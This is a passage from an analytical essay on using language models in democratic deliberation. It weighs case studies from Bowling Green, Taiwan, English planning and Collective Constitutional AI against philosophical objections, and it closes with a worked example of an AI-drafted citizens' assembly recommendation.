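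Warren County's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026) reports nearly 8,000 participants, about 4,000 unique ideas and more than a million votes. Sensemaker's report divided the ideas into 12 topics and 70 subtopics. About 5% of the county's roughly 150,000 people took part, which is a fairer measure than PBS's figure of about 10% of Bowling Green's residents, because the whole county was invited. Each participant cast about 125 votes on average, enough to cover only 3% of the ideas.

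Sensemaker also did not process everything people had written. Horowitz (2025) reported in *BG 2050* that participants had already submitted about 5,500 statements by the final week. The final count was about 4,000, so someone must have removed or merged more than a quarter of the submissions. This may have been sensible, because people often repeat each other, but an evaluation of the AI summary alone would miss any mistakes made at this stage.

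Google Cloud, which supplied the tool, reports in *Warren County, KY is shaping its 25 year plan with Google AI* that the tool saved 28 days of work and that 83% of residents surveyed believed the report would lead to a better plan. Neither figure shows whether the report was accurate. An independent analyst could have checked its accuracy by summarising the same ideas without AI and asking residents to compare the two reports.

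Volunteers in eight groups, covering subjects such as housing and public health, reviewed the AI report's results together with their own ideas and wrote recommendations. The firm that ran the project condensed these into nine priorities, with guidance from a steering committee, and the organisers presented them to the county's governing body on 30 April 2026. The priorities include early childhood education, better land use and a larger convention centre. The volunteers could catch errors in the AI report, but their involvement makes it hard to tell how much the public's votes influenced any one priority.

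A national follow-up, We the People, addressed self-selection. PBS's *What Could BG Be goes nationwide* describes a randomly chosen group of around 2,500 Americans from every congressional district, selected to match the population in age, race, party and other traits. Such a group is a better guide to national opinion than the users of an open website, but most people can't take part.

### Taiwan's assembly on AI and false information

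Taiwan's government also used random selection in 2024, when it asked citizens how large online platforms should use AI against false information. The Ministry of Digital Affairs reports in *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly* that it sent 200,000 text messages to random numbers and received 1,760 valid responses. On 23 March, 447 people met online in 44 groups.

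Stanford's online platform managed speaking time, encouraged quiet members to speak and produced transcripts. These tasks don't require a language model, and human experts answered the groups' questions, so the case is evidence about automated moderation rather than AI summaries.

*Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* (Liu, 2024) reports on a poll whose 436 participants answered the same survey before and after deliberating, which gives it an advantage over the consultations in Camden and Bowling Green. Support for making platforms disclose their algorithms fell from 83.1% to 55.6%. Such a large drop in one afternoon is unlikely to be chance, but without a control group, nobody can tell how much of it came from the discussions and how much from the briefing materials or the experts.

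The results also show how a summary can mislead even when its numbers are correct. The ministry's summary highlights that 85% wanted platforms to take primary responsibility for the integrity of information. But 86% gave the same answer about the government, so at least 71% must have assigned primary responsibility to both. A language model that condensed these results into one sentence could easily report that the public clearly preferred platforms over the government, when it did not.

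Fewer than 1% of the random invitations led to a valid response, and 88% of the participants had a college or graduate degree, so the group was not typical. The civic project vTaiwan had a similar problem at an event on Taiwan's anti-fraud law. People Powered's *vTaiwan’s hybrid approach to digital deliberation with AI* reports that participants were mostly educated people aged 20 to 40, and that organisers let others join online to widen the group.

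The ministry says the assembly's results correspond to a draft anti-fraud law that would require online advertisements to disclose deepfakes. This is a weaker claim than saying that citizens changed the draft.

### Faster summaries in England

English planning departments have tested language models on a more routine task, summarising the residents' responses that a council has to read before it adopts a plan for where to build homes. MHCLG Digital's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026), from the digital team of the UK housing ministry, describes a tool for this called PlanAI. In its first trial, in the Cambridge area, analysis time fell from about 18.5 hours to 16 minutes. The ministry then paid for tests with five more planning authorities, including Hull and Milton Keynes, according to MHCLG Digital's *Stress testing an AI tool to explore its potential*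 (2026).

A saving this large could give officers more time to talk to residents, but it does not show that the summaries are fair. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, imagines a transit plan that attracts 10,000 comments, 200 of them about its effects on one immigrant neighbourhood. A summary might put these under a general category such as "community impact" or leave them out.

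An official who reads a small sample of comments could miss the omission. About 2% of the comments mention the neighbourhood, so a random sample of 50 has a 36% chance of containing none. The official would need to read about 150 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

Weinberg therefore proposes showing participants how the software classified their comments and letting them report mistakes. Weinberg also proposes that independent testers check whether a tool preserves rare and dissenting views about as well as human summarisers do, and that public bodies not use a tool that fails. Polis's developers suggested similar safeguards in 2023, but Weinberg finds that most publicly funded consultations still fall short on this kind of transparency.

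### Public input into a model's own values

The public can also help decide how a model should behave in every conversation. The best-known attempt at this is Collective Constitutional AI, a 2023 experiment by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. It builds on an Anthropic training method that uses a written list of principles, called a constitution, in place of some human annotation. A model picks which of two answers better fits a principle, and its choices become the preference data for further training.

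In one experiment, about 1,000 Americans used Polis to propose and vote on principles for an AI system. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers selected statements with support across opinion groups, merged similar ones and reworded them as principles. About half of the ideas in the resulting constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's own. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and making the model accessible to people with disabilities.

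The researchers then trained one model on each constitution, which gave them a comparison that the public consultations lack. The model with the public's constitution showed less bias on a test of stereotypes about nine social categories, such as age and disability. The two models did about equally well in language and mathematics, and people found them similarly helpful and harmless. They also expressed similar political opinions, so a publicly written constitution did not by itself make the model's default views more representative.

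The way the principles were selected may partly explain this. The public was divided on whether an AI should put the common good or individual liberty first, and the consensus rule left out both positions. A constitution built this way contains the principles the groups agree on, but gives the model no guidance on how to represent their disagreements.

Developers have continued to consult the public, though on a modest scale. In 2024 Anthropic added one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. In 2025 OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people about how its models should behave and changed parts of its published rules in response. In both cases, the company decided which suggestions to adopt. Weinberg calls Anthropic's experiments promising but still at an early stage.

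Governments could also ask the public which tests a model should pass. In Taiwan's assembly, 88% of participants wanted the state's AI evaluation centre to test language models against standards for information integrity. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs reports that international technology companies responded positively to the idea of submitting their models for evaluation, but it does not mention any requirement to do so.

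## Whether these limits make language models incompatible with democratic deliberation

None of the public consultations let a language model make the final decision. Models sorted, summarised or predicted, and people decided what to do with the results. Some critics think even this goes too far, and the evidence of narrow values and imperfect voting rules seems to support them. Put together, their claims form an argument that language models and democratic deliberation are incompatible:

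1. Democratic deliberation needs a real diversity of values.
2. Language models narrow that diversity.
3. There is no neutral way to combine many people's values into one text or one model.
4. Therefore, language models cannot legitimately support democratic deliberation.

### Testing the argument

Deliberation needs diversity. The political theorist Hélène Landemore argues that a group reasons well partly because its members see a problem differently. Maurice Flechtner builds on this work in *The Deliberative Deficit* and makes diversity one of three conditions that a system must meet before anyone can claim that it deliberates. But the diversity has to exist among the participants and in the reasons they hear. A language model that only records the discussion, as a minute-taker does, doesn't need to represent every view itself.

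Language models can narrow this diversity when they supply the opinions themselves. Their default answers lean towards the same values, and groups of simulated citizens start with about a third of the diversity of human groups. When people supply the opinions, the effect depends more on how the system is designed. The Habermas Machine's revised statements gave minorities slightly more weight than their share of the group, whereas a summary of 10,000 comments can easily leave out a minority's views altogether.

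The claim about aggregation is correct, but if it ruled out language models, it would also rule out elections and any citizens' assembly that votes on its recommendations.

The philosophers Lazar and Manuali (2024) make a more convincing objection in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, about transparency rather than neutrality. They ask what reason people on the losing side have to accept a result. The losers of a majority vote can check the count, but nobody can retrace how a language model turned everyone's opinions into a consensus statement, and a second run might produce a different text. The losers also can't rule out that somebody manipulated the model. This is a strong objection to letting a model settle a dispute. It is much weaker if the model only proposes a text and people then vote on it, because the losers can again check the count.

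Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would not follow. A secretary with narrow political views may write slanted minutes, but meetings still have secretaries, because the members can correct the minutes. The argument needs another premise, about the role the model plays:

> The model supplies the values itself or decides how to combine people's views, and the participants cannot notice and correct what it does.

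With this premise, the argument works only against roles that fit the description. A model that stands in for absent citizens fits it well, because they can't correct how it represents them, and so does a model that makes the decision. A mediator whose draft goes to a vote mostly doesn't fit. Summarisers and advisers are harder to classify because people could check their output but few will. A right to correct the model therefore makes a supporting role safe only if people can use that right in practice.

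### What citizens lose if they stop reasoning together

Some objections would remain even if models had no bias. Lazar and Manuali judge four uses of language models (summarising, aggregating opinions, representing voters and facilitating discussion) against six democratic values. These values include participation, the good of taking part in public life oneself, and transformation, the change in people's preferences that comes from engaging with others.

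A perfect AI representative would sacrifice both. Suppose Ana's agent always votes exactly as she would have. It works from opinions she already holds, so she never hears Ben say that at 18 he voted the way his father told him to, and she has no chance to change her mind because of it. Lazar and Manuali admit that politicians often represent people badly too, and they think the experiment is worth running, but they doubt whether more accurate representation could make up for what citizens would no longer do themselves.

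Sætra makes a similar distinction in an essay in Communications of the ACM, granting that technology may be able to optimise the search for consensus but not deliberation itself.

In a draft workshop paper, *Talk to a Human . . . Speak to a Human*, Pressly (2026) argues that even an ideal program could not be a partner in democratic deliberation. Pressly imagines "Citibot", which is publicly owned, free to everyone and deliberates at least as well as a person. Pressly's reasons are that two citizens could have been born in each other's position and both have to live under the laws they are discussing, whereas Citibot can't break a law and be punished for it. Its users can also close the app when they dislike what they hear, but they can't dismiss a neighbour on the bus that way.

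These limits are good reasons not to replace citizens or treat a program as one. They don't rule out a program that helps citizens talk to each other, any more than they rule out an interpreter. The Habermas Machine is a borderline case. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) calls it a very controlled form of deliberation because participants never interact directly, but credits its rounds of critique with moving people beyond their first opinions.

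Pressly expects this reply and answers that even supporting tools could change what citizens are able and willing to do. People used to a patient, well-informed chatbot may start to find others slow and unreasonable, and may get worse at telling good arguments from bad if they let a program do it for them. Pressly cites an MIT study of essay writing in which students who used a language model became less inclined to evaluate its output critically. DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?* similarly argues that assemblies build "deliberative muscles", and that too much automation could make the process smoother but give people less practice.

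There is little direct evidence about such effects on deliberation. In the trial by Li and colleagues, seven minutes with a chatbot slightly improved the discussion that people then held without AI. This is evidence against the idea that every use of a model makes people worse at talking to each other, but the trial didn't test the effects of ten years of use. Pressly doesn't predict a catastrophe. The risk justifies keeping unaided conversation in the process and testing participants' skills over time, but it doesn't yet justify excluding the tools.

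### Whether agreement is the right goal

Even a fair mediator could have the wrong goal. Agonists, such as the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, see conflict as an unavoidable and essential part of politics. In their view, researchers who judge a system by how many people endorse its statements are treating a normal part of democracy as a fault.

Palomo Hernández comes to a similar conclusion, arguing that the Habermas Machine misrepresents Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher it is named after. In Habermas's theory, participants have to be open to agreement, because someone who only wants to impose a view is using strategy rather than argument. But the discussion doesn't have to end in agreement, and in 2022 Habermas called consensus "unattainable". In *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, Zaghouani (2026) reports Volpe's related argument that optimising for consensus may conflict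 with people's autonomy in discussion, particularly if they can't contest how a text represents them.

The Habermas Machine has no setting in which it stops and reports that the group disagrees. But its designers chose this, and they have since accepted that a statement could describe a disagreement. A group also sometimes needs a single text despite its disagreements, as when it writes a law.

An example from Bowling Green shows what can go missing when a model looks for agreement. Connor (2026), in *Computing consensus*, a linguistic anthropologist's study of Polis, examines the statements Claude wrote when Polis's developers asked it for comments that were likely to win consensus. Connor compares them with the residents' own most popular statements from the 2018 consultation. Here are some of them, paired by subject and paraphrased:

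| Claude | Residents | Residents' votes |
|---|---|---|
| Better urban planning would benefit everyone | Developers who profit from the city's growth have too much say in it | 143 agree, 4 disagree |
| Technology should connect the community, not isolate people | The city's utility company should offer internet service to homes | 606 agree, 25 disagree |
| Compromise and understanding can go a long way | Officials with connections to a project should not vote on it | 509 agree, 23 disagree |

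Claude's statements are mostly about what "we" should do, while the residents made demands on the local government and companies. Connor warns of "illusions of consensus", in which a group believes it agrees but has nothing it could act on. The example is weak evidence about current models because the 2023 model worked from its own vague summary rather than the residents' comments, and nobody asked residents to vote on the results.

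The table also counts against the stronger claim that consensus hides conflict. The statement about developers is an accusation, and 97% of the 147 people who took a side on it agreed. People can agree widely about whom they are in conflict with. In this case, the conflict disappeared during the drafting.

Connor's research began with a Dutch organiser, Rogier de la Rive Box, whose civic association tried Polis once and gave it up. Polis had identified a consensus, but the association could see no connection between the statements in it. De la Rive Box thinks that consensus requires discussion in person. Polis only analyses votes, so it can show that the same people want better buses and lower rents even if nobody has thought about how to pay for both. Its results are therefore a reasonable agenda for a meeting but can't adequately replace one, and some of its supporters, including Landemore,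 agree.

Lazar and Manuali doubt that model-written compromises would matter much even in a meeting. They suspect that if the stakes were higher than in an experiment, people would quickly sort the statements by party. They also doubt that politics lacks proposals. A compromise's success usually depends on the interests of those who would have to accept it. No experiment has yet tested this with participants who had something to lose.

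### Hidden norms and private owners

Engineers who build a mediator have to decide what counts as success. Palomo Hernández notes that the Habermas Machine's designers chose efficiency, fairness and scalability, and argues that none of these is a neutral standard. Even the example questions they gave a language model to imitate reflect choices. One was whether horoscopes are good for people to read. Another was whether to "further" increase taxes on corporations, which suggests that these taxes have already gone up. Palomo Hernández proposes that any democratic procedure should pass two tests: people must be able to challenge everything, including the procedure itself, and every result must stay open to later challenge.

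Human-run assemblies often fail these tests too, since organisers usually set the question and the timetable. Palomo Hernández acknowledges that many of the criticisms apply to other organised forms of deliberation, and that participants could choose the Habermas Machine's questions themselves. The objection is therefore a stronger reason to publish the design and give participants power over it than to avoid software.

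Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025) argue more radically, in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, that the search for technical fixes distracts people from asking whether small assemblies are a good idea and who controls the AI industry. They would prefer mass politics driven by collective actors such as unions and parties. Their objection is to assemblies as much as to AI, so it would also apply to an assembly that used no AI. A reader who thinks assemblies are useful can reject this objection, but who controls the AI industry would remain a serious question.

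Palomo Hernández's suspicion about Google's motives is also political, because people who see AI as socially useful may demand less regulation of the companies that make it. In practice, a supplier could also replace its model between an assembly's second and third weekend, or raise the price once a city depends on it. De la Rive Box's association dropped Polis partly over data protection, because the organisation behind it is American.

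A public body doesn't have to rely on a privately owned model. It can run an openly available one on its own computers, and Pressly's Citibot is publicly owned by definition. But the public body also needs people who can test the system, and Weinberg argues that democratic institutions currently lack the capacity to govern AI-supported deliberation well. A council that owned its model but had nobody to examine it would be little better off than Camden was with its supplier's vote predictions.

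### The case for scale

Defenders of these tools point out that most people never get to deliberate. Palomo Hernández reports that Landemore thinks AI could help by running massive online deliberations or many small assemblies with changing members, though she accepts that this would only approximate the ideal of everyone deliberating together. For most citizens, the realistic alternative to an AI-supported discussion is no discussion, so critics who compare it with a good face-to-face discussion are making the wrong comparison for those citizens.

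Slow deliberation also harms people. Tessler and colleagues describe how the United States revised its rules for allocating donated kidneys. The old system considered how long patients had waited and how many years of life they could expect to gain, and critics thought it might discriminate against elderly people. It took 20 years and many rounds of consultation with patients, doctors and the public to produce a new formula with ten variables, which medical practitioners and patient groups praised.

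If a million people deliberate for four hours each, in groups of ten with one facilitator, the participants spend 4 million hours and the facilitators 400,000. Replacing every facilitator with a model would therefore save only about 9% of the total time. Low and colleagues make the same point about AI mediators, which don't reduce the reading and writing that participants have to do. Lazar and Manuali likewise think that voters' unwillingness to spend the time is a bigger obstacle than a shortage of facilitators. But if all the groups met on the same day, an organiser would need 100,000 trained facilitators, which is hardly possible. Models can do this work instead, though people would still have to be willing to take part.

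Inclusion also depends on who gets heard among those taking part. Tessler and colleagues suggest that a model could ask participants clarifying questions and help them put their views into words, so that articulate people have less of an advantage. They admit that this coaching carries a risk of manipulation.

Defenders also point out that human facilitators and civil servants have their own biases. Lazar and Manuali agree but want a higher standard for models, for three reasons. Humans can be held responsible for their mistakes. Many people's biases tend to cancel out, whereas a widely used model repeats the same bias everywhere. The public can also expect more of a model because developers can work on its abilities directly.

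The argument about responsibility is the least convincing of these, because an official who signs a summary can answer for it regardless of who drafted it. The argument about repeated bias is strong when every council in a country uses the same model, but weaker for a single consultation, where a human team's biases wouldn't be cancelled out by other teams' either. A model is also easier to test than a civil servant. An auditor can have it summarize a thousand altered versions of a consultation to find out which comments it drops, but a civil servant would refuse to do this.

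### Limits on a model's role

Several authors reject both full automation and a complete ban, but they disagree about which uses are acceptable. Lazar and Manuali separate the formal public sphere, where officially sanctioned bodies deliberate and decide, from the informal one, where people follow the news, argue and form opinions. They want language models kept well away from formal decisions. In the informal sphere, they see uses for them in moderating online content, ranking social media posts by better criteria than outrage, translating and simplifying official information, and hosting discussions that aren't meant to settle anything.

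This protects the procedures that losers have to accept, but it puts models where their values may have the most influence. An assembly has perhaps a hundred members, while a model that ranks posts or answers questions before an election reaches millions, and no vote corrects it. Lazar and Manuali don't think the models available when they wrote were ready for these roles, and they call for developers to train and test models specifically for them. They also believe that, with carefully chosen criteria, models could summarise public submissions to governments, even though this is part of a formal process.

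In *The Deliberative Deficit*, Flechtner distinguishes between treating a model's output as help from a tool and treating it as a contribution from an "epistemic agent". A tool supports people's reasoning while they keep the authority to judge what counts as a good reason. An epistemic agent's contributions carry weight of their own, as a fellow member's would. Flechtner accepts current models as tools for preparing information, translating, organising meetings, prompting individual reflection and flagging breaches of the rules of discussion. He rejects them as epistemic agents because groups of models showed little diversity and only small, unreliable gains in shared reasoning.

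As a practical test, he also asks whether users try to argue with the model or convince it. That seems too strict, because a chatbot that prompts reflection, one of the uses he approves of, works by having a conversation, and the one in Li and colleagues' trial did so without taking a position. A more useful test would be whether people change their minds because of the model's conclusions or because of reasons they can assess themselves. Even then, calling a model a tool doesn't make its output accurate, and a bad summary misleads even people who treat it as only a summary.

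Zaghouani turns the idea of human control into a detailed design. People ratify the final text and can veto it, and the software scores each draft on more than its popularity:

$$\text{score} = \alpha \cdot \text{endorsement} + \beta \cdot \text{coverage} + \gamma \cdot \text{diversity} - \delta \cdot \text{erasure}$$

Coverage measures how well the draft reflects each cluster of opinions, and diversity how well it reflects the minority clusters. Erasure is a penalty for leaving out important criticisms. With invented figures and a weight of 0.25 for each part, two drafts might compare like this:

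| Draft | Endorsement | Coverage | Diversity | Erasure | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and agreeable | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Names the disagreement | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.54 |

The first draft would win if only endorsement counted. Zaghouani recognises that the weights are political choices and wants facilitators and participants' representatives to agree in advance on limits for them. Each draft must also list the conflicts it leaves unresolved.

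In a design that Zaghouani offers as a blueprint for testing, participants could trace every clause to the comments behind it. The software would check each link by removing the comment, rewriting the clause and looking for a change. Anyone could challenge a clause that misrepresents them, up to about three times per round, and members of small clusters would get extra challenges. The scores rely on how similar two texts are, which is a likely weakness because opposing statements such as "lower the voting age" and "don't lower the voting age" are very similar.

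### A recommendation that members can amend

These positions are easier to compare with an example. Suppose 100 members of a citizens' assembly have spent three weekends discussing the voting age. Sixty want to lower it to 16 for local elections, and 40 want to keep it at 18. Twenty-five of the 40 worry that parents would influence how children living at home vote. A model receives the notes from every table and drafts a recommendation to lower the age for local elections and improve civic education. Members can amend any sentence by majority vote and then adopt or reject the whole text.

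The incompatibility argument fails here because the members supply the values and can change the wording. However, changes need a majority, so the rules don't protect a minority from a draft that suits the majority. If the draft leaves out the worry about parents, the 25 members can propose adding it, but the other 75 can vote them down. The assembly could close this gap by letting any 20 members attach a dissenting statement.

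Omissions are also harder to notice than mistakes. Members who read a fluent draft will probably correct its mistakes before they think about what is missing. The organiser could have each table write down its main reasons before anyone sees the draft, and then compare those reasons with the draft.

Lazar and Manuali's rule would probably exclude the model, since an assembly set up by a government is an officially sanctioned body. But their main reason for the rule hardly applies here, because the outcome depends on a vote that everyone can count. When a rule and the reason for it conflict, the reason should matter more, and here it supports allowing the draft.

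By Flechtner's standard, the same draft could be acceptable in one assembly and unacceptable in another. Members use the model as a tool when they argue about whether a sentence says what they mean, but they treat it as an authority when someone defends the sentence because "the AI has already weighed up both sides" and the others give in. The organiser can look for signs of such deference, for example by asking members to explain the recommendation in their own words.

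Sætra and Pressly would have less to object to here than in the Habermas Machine experiments, because the members have talked face to face. But writing is part of deliberation too. People who seemed to agree may discover that they don't when they have to choose between "should" and "could", and they can miss that disagreement if they are given a finished draft. A cautious organiser could let the model write the background section and have the members write the recommendation themselves, though the final session would take longer.

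For agonists, the most important right is the right to reject the text, and members must be able to use it in practice. If the organiser has promised the government a recommendation by Sunday evening, members will feel pressure to adopt something. They should be free to submit two opposing recommendations, or to report that they could not agree. By Palomo Hernández's first test, they should also be able to decide to stop using the model.

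The company that owns the model still has some influence over the first draft. The assembly can reduce this influence without buying or building anything by publishing the table notes, with names removed, so that members or outsiders can write a competing draft using a different model or none.
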